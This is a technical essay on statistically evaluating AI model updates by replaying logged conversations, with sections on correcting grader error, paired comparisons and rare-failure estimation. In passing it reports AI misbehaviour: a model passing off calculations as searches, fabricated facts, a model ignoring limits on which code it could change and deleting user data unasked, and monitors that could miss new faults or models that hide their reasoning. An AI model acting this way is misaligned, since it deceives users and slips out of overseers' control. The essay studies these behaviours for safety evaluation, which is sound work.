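The size of the penalty is debatable, since a longer answer may contain something the patient needed to know, but the order of these two models doesn't depend much on it. GPT-5.1 led by 1.1 points with answers 1,318 characters longer, so any penalty above about 0.42 points per 500 characters puts GPT-5 ahead, and OpenAI's estimate is seven times that. A company with its own rubric can make a similar adjustment by having the incumbent model answer the same prefixes briefly and at length, and measuring how much the score rises with length.

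### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader makes two kinds of mistake: it misses faults, and it flags replies that have none. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of faultless replies that it leaves alone. Let *θ* be the true rate of faulty replies, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The rate of flagged replies, *p*, is made up of real faults that the grader caught and false alarms:

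*p* = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *c*).

Multiplying out gives *p* = *θ*(*s* + *c* − 1) + (1 − *c*), and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models that grade other models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The formula only works if the grader is better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) defines this as having a true positive rate higher than the false positive rate. Otherwise, the formula's denominator is zero or negative.

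Suppose a grader looks for false promises with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It flags 1.5 percent of the incumbent's replies and 1.9 percent of the candidate's. The true rates are then

incumbent: (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.89 ≈ 0.56%,

candidate: (0.019 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.009 / 0.89 ≈ 1.01%.

The flagged rates made the candidate look about a quarter worse than the incumbent, but it actually makes false promises 1.8 times as often. False alarms hid most of the gap. The grader raises 300 flags in 20,000 of the incumbent's replies, and only about 101 are real. The other 199 or so are false alarms that would occur with almost any model. Lee and colleagues show that, for a grader with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below (1 − *c*)/(2 − *s* − *c*). That threshold is about 9 percent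 for this grader, so its raw rates overstate the frequency of every fault rarer than that.

The calculation assumed that the grader is equally reliable on both models' replies. Suppose its specificity is 99 percent on the incumbent but 98.6 percent on the candidate, perhaps because the candidate often writes "I'll make sure this gets sorted out", which the grader takes for a promise. Then the candidate's true rate is

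(0.019 + 0.986 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.986 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.886 ≈ 0.56%.

The difference between the models has vanished. Four extra false alarms per 1,000 faultless replies account for all of it.

OpenAI suspected unequal specificity in its results on GPT-5.5's made-up facts, because removing identifying data may have produced more false alarms for one model than for the other. The GPT-5.5 card contains a clearer case. On a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of replies without prohibited hateful content fell from 94.3 percent for GPT-5.4 to 86.8 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score, although its policies allow such translations.

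A developer could look for such a difference by having people label faultless replies from both models and comparing the false-alarm rates. But the developer would need nearly 6,000 faultless replies from each model for a gap between 1.0 and 1.4 percent to be twice its standard error. Having people read only the flagged replies, without knowing which model wrote them, is much less work. With 20,000 replies per model, they would read 680 in total. If the specificities are equal, the readers will confirm about 101 faults by the incumbent and 182 by the candidate. If the candidate merely triggers more false alarms, they will confirm about 101 and 102. This method doesn't count the faults that the grader missed, so it is still reliable only if the grader misses about the same share for both models.

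### When correction makes things worse

Measuring a grader's reliability once and reusing the figures for every new candidate saves on expensive human labels, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33.0 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 49.3 to 19.4 points behind.

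The reason is the denominator of the formula, *s* + *c* − 1. Statisticians call it Youden's *J*, and it runs from 0 for a grader that is no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. Here it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the numerator, including the error from assuming that the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers. When Fiedler measured sensitivity and specificity for each model separately, the result no longer gave false confidence, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be very informative.

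Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. He treats these figures as warning signs, since a comparison can pass this check and still be unsound. On math questions, for example, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data were consistent with equal values of *J*. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

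Graders this weak make the problem look worse than it is with a good grader looking for a clearly defined fault. In the refund example, *J* was 0.89, so dividing by it magnified the numerator only slightly. The problem there was in the numerator itself, where a 0.4-point change in specificity was as large as the difference under study.

### How good the graders are

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1 percent sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8 percent specificity). The study then corrected its counts for 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that sensitivity and specificity stayed constant across them.

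A specificity of 96.8 percent is adequate for a common fault. For a fault that occurs in one reply in 200, it would produce more than six false alarms for every real case. The figure also rests on three mistakes in 94 pairs, and a calibration set of that size is too small to distinguish a specificity of 99 percent from one of 98.6.

Graders improve as models improve. Sheahan compared three OpenAI models on a set of harmless and problematic conversations. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older o3 while avoiding false alarms, and o3 did better than o1. GPT-5's severity estimates were also closest to those of human experts.

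Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity when faults are rare, because a random sample contains too few of them. Developers therefore collect known cases. OpenAI uses a monitor to search its staff's coding sessions for misbehaviour. For GPT-5.5, it tested the monitor on 21 real transcripts that the company had labelled severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The monitor read each transcript ten times and rated it severity 3 or higher 97.6 percent of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69 percent. Graders are usually tested on clear cases, so developers will normally see figures like the first, even though a candidate may mostly produce borderline faults. Known cases can also be unrepresentative because of how they were found. If an earlier version of the monitor found them, the test leaves out the faults that such monitors miss.

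All these figures are calculated by taking human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues state the assumption that people either agree on a label or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. A developer can check for false promises of a refund more reliably by looking for the refund in the order database. No such record shows whether a reply was condescending, and a grader that disagrees with one person about it may agree with another.

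### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

If people have to label some replies anyway, the developer could ignore the grader and use their labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected machine estimate has lower variance than a human-only one, given the same number of human labels and unlimited machine labels. They then tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. In the version of the paper published at a 2026 conference, none of the seven gave a corrected estimate that beat the human-only one, though stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected estimate from the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did beat the human-only one. Stronger models have appeared since, so the Chatbot Arena result may not hold for them.

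When faults are rare, an automated grader needs higher specificity to improve on human labels alone. With the refund grader's sensitivity of 90 percent and a true fault rate of 0.56 percent, the condition that Lee and colleagues derive requires a specificity of about 99.6 percent. If the specificity is 99 percent, a developer who labels a random sample of replies would get a better estimate by counting the faults in that sample than by correcting the grader's results.

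Prediction-powered inference uses both sets of labels without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The developer runs the grader on all the replies, has people label a random sample of them, and uses the sample to measure by how much the grader overcounts or undercounts:

*θ̂* = *p̂* − (1/*m*) Σ (grader's label − human label),

where *p̂* is the share of the remaining replies that the grader flags and *m* is the number of replies with human labels. Suppose the grader flags 1.5 percent of 18,000 replies. In a random sample of another 2,000, it flags 32, and people find 12 real faults. The grader has therefore counted 20 too many in 2,000, or one percentage point, and the estimate is 0.5 percent.

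Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples this estimate varies less than the one from sensitivity and specificity. It isn't necessarily better than using human labels alone. By their formulas, the refund grader raises so many false alarms that the simple version has about twice the variance of counting the faults in the 2,000 human-labelled replies.

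A refined version called PPI++ solves this by giving the machine labels only as much weight as they deserve:

*θ̂* = *Ȳ* + *λ*(*p̂* − *p̂*ₘ),

where *Ȳ* is the share of faults in the human-labelled sample, *p̂*ₘ is the share of that sample that the grader flags, and *λ* is the weight. If the grader is useless, *λ* goes to zero and only the human labels count. For the refund grader the best weight is about 0.3, which makes the 2,000 human labels about as informative as 2,700 would be on their own. That is a useful saving, but a smaller one than the phrase "automated grading" might suggest.

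The human-labelled sample must be drawn at random from the replies under study. If the developer adds known false promises to get more faulty examples, prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Lee and colleagues show this in a simulation, where the estimate from sensitivity and specificity stays unbiased as long as the grader's error rates on faulty and faultless replies are the same in the labelled sample as in the replies under study. They also give a rule for dividing the labelling budget in that case. For the refund grader, the rule gives about 21 faultless replies for every faulty one, because false alarms are the main source of uncertainty.

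When comparing two models, it is more robust to label a random sample of each model's replies and apply PPI++ to each model separately. In Fiedler's biology test, only this method put the right model ahead, but with Mistral Large as the grader, it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

### Finding faults that nobody listed

An update can also introduce a fault that the developer didn't think to look for. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced a habit of passing off browser calculations as searches, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. A user who asks how much a monthly payment would be may get the right number but wrongly believe that the model looked something up. The number would pass an exact check, and a grader that isn't asked about this deception could easily approve the reply.

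Williams and colleagues use an automated audit of the regenerated replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list. They then write a grader for each new kind, keep its instructions fixed and count how often the misbehaviour occurs. They applied the audit retrospectively to a replay of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

The researchers rightly call this limited evidence of sensitivity. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 releases they studied, so they could test the audit on only one fault. An audit that catches only half of all new faults would pass such a test half the time. The fault was also fairly common. GPT-5.4 later showed it in about 35 of every 100,000 live replies (far more often than the replay had forecast), and at that rate a sample of 200,000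 replies contains about 70 examples. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear about twice in the same sample. The test also can't include faults that no one has noticed.

The audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour. Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a fault would have to be for them to rule it out. They assumed that there are at most ten new kinds of fault, and that the audit has perfect recall, meaning it recognises any new fault that appears at least ten times. In a sample of about 700,000 replies, a fault with a frequency of 0.00286 percent appears 20 times on average, and has less than a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten such faults, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent. This calculation accounts for chance in sampling, but it depends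 on the assumption of perfect recall, for which the main evidence is calculator hacking.

OpenAI tried a more informative test on the coding monitor for GPT-5.5. It removed all or nearly all the detail about one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions, then checked how the monitor scored examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the cases that had counted as severity 3 at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them at level 3 or higher. Since human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, most examples of a new serious fault would not have reached them. OpenAI says it is building further stages of monitoring to pick out unusual cases at the lower levels. A developer with a list of 20 faults can run the same test on an audit 20 times, leaving out a different fault each time. This is much better evidence than one success,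 but it covers only faults that people were able to think of or notice.

Users' reactions can also help identify bad outputs. Sheahan had models search old ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood was getting worse, then judge whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, a user asked in ambiguous terms for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows, without asking or making a backup. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and reported that the data was gone.

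A replay would probably miss that fault, because nobody runs the candidate's macro. It would also miss a habit Sheahan found in another conversation, where the assistant ended almost every message over eight turns with the same offer instead of doing the next step. Each message was harmless by itself, so a replay that regenerates one reply can't show the pattern. Reactions in the log are therefore most useful before the replay, when the developer can use complaints about the incumbent to add to the faults the grader looks for in both models.

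When an audit or a grader finds more faults in the candidate, someone still has to work out what the faults have in common, because a slightly higher overall rate is hard for a developer to act on. OpenAI sorted the flagged coding sessions for GPT-5.5 by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong, and people reviewed the resulting groups, which covered 86.4 percent of the flags. GPT-5.5 was clearly more likely than GPT-5.4 to act as though existing work were its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, or start making changes when the user had only asked a question.

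### What graders learn from the model's reasoning

Several of the faults that Williams and colleagues list are hard to detect from the reply alone. For example, they define "fabricated facts" as presenting information as true even though the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. To detect deceptive faults like this, their graders read the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers. Without the trace, a grader would have to know the facts independently and still couldn't tell a lie from an honest mistake.

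Williams and colleagues measured how much the reasoning traces helped, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. When they replayed those conversations to predict the rates of the deceptive faults, the average error factor was 2.5 with the traces and 3.1 without. The difference was not statistically significant, and they expect the importance of traces to vary by fault. So an outside evaluator who can't see the reasoning may still get useful rates, though probably not for every kind of deception.

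A reasoning trace can also mislead a grader. In one of OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5, a patient suggested a diagnosis, and the grader had to judge from the model's reasoning whether the suggestion had influenced its answer. The model treated the suggestion warily in its reasoning and didn't cite it as evidence, so the grader concluded that the model hadn't used it. But across many runs, the model chose the diagnosis more often when the patient had suggested it.

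If a candidate reasons less openly than the incumbent, the grader's sensitivity falls for the candidate alone. Suppose the candidate makes false promises in 1.01 percent of replies, but the grader catches only half of them. With a specificity of 99 percent, the grader flags 0.5 percent of replies correctly and about 1 percent wrongly, for a total of 1.5 percent. The incumbent has the same flagged rate, although the candidate makes almost twice as many false promises. Reading the flagged replies wouldn't reveal the problem, because the missed false promises are in the unflagged replies.

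Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide what they intend. GPT-5.5 gave little cause for alarm because it could rarely control its written reasoning. When told to control some feature of it, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.2 percent of 50,000-character traces, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which makes the danger more pressing. When a fault has visible consequences, such as a refund that never reached the order database, the developer can check the outcome without relying on the trace.

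## Comparing the two models statistically

After a grader labels the replies, the developer has a count of faults for each model and has to work out whether chance could explain the difference. The log already holds the current model's answers, but the developer should still replay the same inputs through both models, so that any distortion in the replay affects both counts.

Giving both models the same inputs also removes noise. Some conversations are hard for any model, and a candidate that happened to get more of them would look worse than it is. With shared inputs, a hard conversation lowers both models' scores.

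Suppose a shop replays 10,000 inputs through both models, with these results:

| | Candidate succeeds | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent succeeds | 9,350 | 150 |
| Incumbent fails | 180 | 320 |

The incumbent fails on 500 inputs (5.0 percent) and the candidate on 470 (4.7 percent). The 9,670 inputs on which the models agree cancel out, so the difference comes from the other 330. If *b* is the number of inputs that only the candidate fails, *c* the number that only the incumbent fails, and *n* the total, then

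difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (150 − 180) / 10,000 = −0.30 percentage points,

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n* = √329.91 / 10,000 ≈ 0.18 points.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.66 to +0.06.

If each model were tested on a separate sample of 10,000 inputs and the failure rates were the same, the standard error would be 0.30 points and the interval would run from −0.90 to +0.30. The shop would need about 28,000 inputs per model to match the precision it gets from testing both models on the same 10,000.

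*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that pairing subtracts 2Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)/*n* from the variance of the estimated difference between the models, where *x* is a model's average score on an input over many answers and *n* is the number of inputs. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that the two models do poorly on the same inputs, which is likely when one is an update of the other. It helps little with a rare fault that occurs on different inputs in each model.

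*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the variance of the paired difference is about *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of the score of a single model with success rate *p*. The shop can use this rule of thumb before the replay, when it knows only that the incumbent fails 5 percent of the time. The rule gives a standard error of 0.22 points, fairly close to the real 0.18.

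### Showing that the candidate is no worse

The interval includes zero, so the replay hasn't shown that the candidate is better. The shop may still want the update for another reason, such as a lower price. In that case it needs evidence that the candidate isn't appreciably worse, and has to decide how much worse it would accept. If it sets this non-inferiority margin at 0.1 percentage points, or ten extra failures per 10,000 replies, the candidate passes because the upper end of the interval is 0.06.

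This is a stricter test than finding no significant difference. If the shop had replayed only 1,000 inputs, and the incumbent alone had failed on 18 and the candidate alone on 15, the interval would have run from −1.43 to +0.83 points. That difference isn't significant either, but the interval includes a worsening eight times as large as the margin.

The candidate passed at 10,000 inputs only because it came out ahead. If the two models were equally good and disagreed on 3.3 percent of inputs, as here, a replay of this size would pass the candidate only about 8 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance the shop would need

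*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.033 / 0.001² ≈ 259,000 inputs.

A team has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on how much harm the failures would do. Teams with limited resources may be tempted to widen it afterward, but that makes the test worthless, since almost any candidate will pass if the margin is wide enough. The margin should also allow for small losses that may add up over many updates.

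*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance and adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Since the model hasn't changed, the 95 percent interval should include zero about 19 times in 20. If it excludes zero much more often, the intervals are too narrow. The paper cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small, which makes their intervals too narrow.

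### New failures

The average doesn't show the 150 inputs that the incumbent handled correctly and the candidate got wrong. A customer who changes her delivery date through the assistant every week will notice if the update breaks that request. Someone whose request always failed has probably stopped asking, and may never find out that the update fixed it. Other software may also depend on the old answers. But a first-time visitor with a missing parcel has no earlier answer to compare with the new one, so a new failure harms her no more than an old one. New failures therefore deserve extra weight mainly in products that people use repeatedly for the same tasks.

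Researchers first studied these failures in classifiers and called them negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. The shop's rate is 1.5 percent. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that negative flips were common in text classifiers even after very small changes to training.

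Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips across a variety of updates and tasks, including updates within one model family, with the highest rates above 60 percent. Some of the high counts come from the scoring, since summarisation is scored on a continuous scale and even a small drop can count as a flip. Flips were more frequent when the average improvement was smaller, so an update that barely moves the average, like the shop's, may still have changed a lot of individual answers.

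*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that would predict which answers an update breaks and found none that works everywhere. Developers therefore can't count on predicting new failures and have to run the candidate to find them. The study divides the number of new failures by the number of inputs the old model got right, which gives the shop 150/9,500, or 1.6 percent. The two definitions differ much more when the old model often fails, so developers should report which one they use.

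Some of the 150 apparent losses would have occurred without the update. Suppose the shop runs the old model twice and finds that 120 inputs fail only the first time and another 120 fail only the second. The second run has then "broken" 120 inputs even though the model is the same. *No Universal Signal* avoids this by always taking the model's most likely next word, which makes the answers reproducible. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study. His advice is better for a replay, since customers will get the model at its normal temperature.

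The shop can instead have both models answer each of the 150 inputs ten more times. It chose these inputs because the candidate failed and the incumbent succeeded, and both results may have been luck, so it should leave out the original answers. If the candidate now fails an input nine times in ten and the incumbent fails it once, the candidate is almost certainly worse on that input, and someone should read it.

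### Several answers to each input

Repeated answers also make the average more precise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that one model run twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller separates this noise from the variation between inputs. With *K* answers from each model to each input, the variance of the difference is

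(ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / *n*,

where ω² is how much the true difference between the models varies from input to input, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's answers to the same input.

The shop can estimate all three. The incumbent's two runs disagreed on 2.4 percent of inputs, and σ² is half that rate, or 0.012. If the candidate is equally variable, answer noise accounts for 0.024 of the 0.033 total variance per input, which leaves 0.009 for ω². With four answers per input from each model, the total would fall to 0.015 and the standard error to 0.12 points. If the estimated difference stayed at −0.30, the interval would run from −0.54 to −0.06, and the shop would have shown that the candidate is better.

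This takes 80,000 replies instead of 20,000. If the shop had used them for 40,000 inputs with one answer from each model, the standard error would have been even lower, at 0.09 points, because new inputs reduce both kinds of noise while repeated answers reduce only one. Repeating makes sense when inputs are scarce or take a lot of work to prepare, as with a coding task whose files the developer has to restore.

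Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds input noise in paired comparisons, so repeating each input can help a lot on a small fixed test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The answers to each input must be averaged before calculating the standard error, because 40 answers to one input are not 40 independent observations. Miller warns against calculating the standard error as if they were.

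### Several turns from each user

Turns from the same user aren't independent either. If the candidate mishandles a customer's unusual order, it will probably do so in several of her messages. Suppose the shop's 10,000 inputs came from 2,000 customers with five turns each, and that the difference between the models has a correlation of 0.2 between two turns from the same customer. Miller's formula for clustered data adds the covariance of every such pair to the variance. Each turn has four partners, so for groups of equal size *m* and correlation ρ the variance grows by a factor of

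1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8.

The shop's 10,000 turns then give about as much information as 5,600 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.24 points and the interval widens to run from −0.78 to +0.18, so the candidate no longer passes the margin of 0.1.

The size of the correction varies a lot. When Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models, they were 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on another reading test, RACE-H.

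When users contribute different numbers of turns, the developer can resample by user. This means drawing users at random with replacement, keeping all of each user's turns, recalculating the difference, and repeating this a few thousand times to see how much the difference varies. *A Calibrated Instrument* resamples by question in the same way, keeping all paraphrases of a question together. If the developer doesn't keep related items together, the null test won't reveal the mistake. A user's turns are correlated because the update affects them similarly, and a null test has no update.

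Alternatively, the shop can use one turn per customer, but it then estimates a rate per customer instead of per reply. A small random sample from a very large service rarely includes many turns from one person, so clustering matters most for smaller products.

### Twenty faults at once

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 faults. If an update changed none of them and a developer ran 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Faults in the same replies often occur together, which lowers this figure somewhat.

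The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level equally among the tests. With 20 tests, a difference counts only if it is significant at 0.25 percent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent, even if the tests are related. But a difference then has to be at least 3.02 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, so the developer needs nearly twice as many inputs for the same chance of detecting a real change.

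A second replay is often more practical. The developer tests all 20 faults at the 5 percent level, expects about one false alarm, and retests only the flagged faults on fresh inputs. An unchanged fault has a 5 percent chance of being flagged in each round, so about 0.25 percent of unchanged faults are flagged in both. The retest needs fresh inputs because the original ones would largely reproduce the same chance results.

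Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If the candidate must stay within a margin on every fault, adding tests makes a good candidate more likely to fail. It doesn't help a bad candidate, which must still pass the test for the fault it made worse. If a good candidate has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. A developer should therefore set strict margins only for the few faults that could block a release, name those faults before the replay, and treat the other results as leads to investigate.

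### Faults that hardly ever appear

Suppose the shop replays 100,000 inputs and the candidate never reveals another customer's address. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 100,000, so that is the upper 95 percent bound on the rate. In general, the bound after *n* inputs with no cases is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A shop with a million conversations a month could still have about 30 such disclosures in that time.

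Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. To tell a rate of 10 per 100,000 from one of 15, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 80 percent power and separate samples, a developer needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00010 + 0.00015) / 0.00005² ≈ 784,000 replies per model.

Pairing helps only if the models fail on the same inputs. If 5 in every 100,000 inputs make both fail, the number of inputs needed falls to about 470,000. Most companies can't reliably detect smaller changes. In the live traffic that Williams and colleagues measured, unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.0 per 100,000 under GPT-5.2 to 3.7 under GPT-5.4. Reliably detecting a change of that size would take about four million replies from each model.

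The search for unknown faults has a similar limit. To get the threshold for their audit of about 700,000 live replies, Williams and colleagues divided a 5 percent risk of a miss equally among at most ten new kinds of fault. Each kind may then have a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times, the number at which they assumed the audit would find it. If a fault with rate θ appears λ = 700,000 × θ times on average, the condition is very nearly

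Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ/*k*! ≤ 0.005, summed over *k* = 0 to 9.

The left side is 7.0 percent at λ = 15, 1.5 percent at λ = 18 and 0.50 percent at λ = 20. The threshold is therefore 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

Allowing for 100 new kinds instead of the guessed ten would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption of perfect recall matters much more. If the audit detected only half of all occurrences, at random, and needed ten detected cases, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it couldn't detect some kind of fault at all, adding more replies wouldn't reveal that fault.

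### Oversampling risky inputs

Plain sampling usually misses very rare faults, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that it can also greatly overestimate how often they occur. If a fault that occurs once in 100,000 replies appears in a sample of 10,000, the estimated rate will be at least ten times too high.

Taking extra inputs from risky groups and reweighting the results helps here too. In general, if *P* is an input's probability under uniform sampling and *Q* its probability under the skewed sampling, the estimate is

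rate = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*),

where *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With a log the weights are exact, because the developer chose both probabilities. (They correct only for the developer's own choices, not for changes in traffic after release.)

Suppose 90 percent of cases of this fault come from 1 percent of the shop's traffic, perhaps messages that threaten legal action. The shop draws 50,000 inputs from that group and 50,000 from the rest. It can expect about 45 failures from the risky group, compared with one in a uniform sample of 100,000. Each of the 45 has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so together they give an estimated rate of 0.9 per 100,000, close to the true rate of 1.

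However, a failure in the half of the sample drawn from ordinary traffic has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98, so it counts as much as 99 failures in the risky group. About 95 percent of such replays will contain no failures from ordinary traffic, and their estimates will look very precise. In the rest, a single such failure will more than triple the estimate. Even the best division of the sample would reduce the number of replies needed only about sixfold, because a tenth of the failures are scattered through ordinary traffic.

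Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, had a program learn which inputs to oversample. They tested three small models on school math problems made from templates whose names and numbers could vary. The program starts with uniform sampling, finds which values occur in the failures, samples those more often and repeats this ten times. It always mixes in some uniform sampling so that no weight becomes very large. The failures were far from random. On one template, about 82 percent of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

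In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, but on several templates it saved less than half the runs, or none. The best result came from counting a failure only when the majority vote of 16 answers was wrong. With four answers, the same model on the same template showed almost no gain. Kim and colleagues explain that voting filters out random errors and leaves the systematic ones, and they expect the method to work less well on single answers. A customer gets a single answer, so the best result is a poor guide to what a shop would save. Recorded conversations also don't come as templates with a few adjustable values.

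A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives the bad answer, even though the input is ordinary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When each model answered once per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent. A replay with one answer per input could easily miss such a difference.

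To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Rewording a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability of harm for the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent. A precise estimate for one recorded message may therefore be of little use for predicting how the model will answer the next customer who asks the same thing in other words.

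*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered and periodically shifts effort toward partly written replies that seem more likely to end in the fault, judging by the model's internal representations. The method requires access to those representations but no second model.

Other methods extrapolate from the test inputs to a much larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test input is to produce a behaviour, then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in the larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 inputs to 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution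 as the test inputs, and a line through ten points depends heavily on which inputs the test included.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. It makes a model fail more often, draws one batch of answers, and extrapolates the trend in the logarithm of the failure rate back to the model of interest. As a cross-check, it reweights the failures in the same batch. The extrapolation goes wrong if the trend isn't straight, and the reweighting does if a few failures carry most of the weight or if the amplified model rarely produces the failures that matter. Since the two methods fail for different reasons, a large gap between their estimates is a warning that at least one is wrong.

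Teams usually use the current model's past failures to decide which inputs are risky, so their sample will contain many of that model's failures and few of the candidate model's new ones. The candidate will then tend to look safer than it is, except in the occasional replay where one of its new failures appears with a very large weight. To reduce this bias, teams can first run the candidate on a uniform sample, add any new kinds of failure to the risky group, and then draw fresh inputs for the final estimate.

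## Adjusting for changes in the inputs

A confidence interval from a replay shows how the two models would compare on more inputs like the recorded ones. It doesn't account for later changes in the inputs, and replaying more of the log doesn't help with that. For example, replaying a million conversations from December gives a precise estimate of how the candidate would have done in December, but that estimate may not hold in January if the inputs change.

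Four kinds of change can make replay results a poor forecast. The mix of inputs may change, for example to more coding requests and less casual chat. The right answer to an input may change. Users may start sending inputs unlike any in the log. The release itself may also change how people use the system. Developers can correct for a new mix by reweighting the log, but they need information from outside the log for the other changes.

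### Detecting each kind of change

Changes in the inputs to chat assistants seem to be mostly changes in the mix of tasks. Anthropic (2026) compared samples of conversations with its model Claude from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent as more casual users signed up. But almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples.

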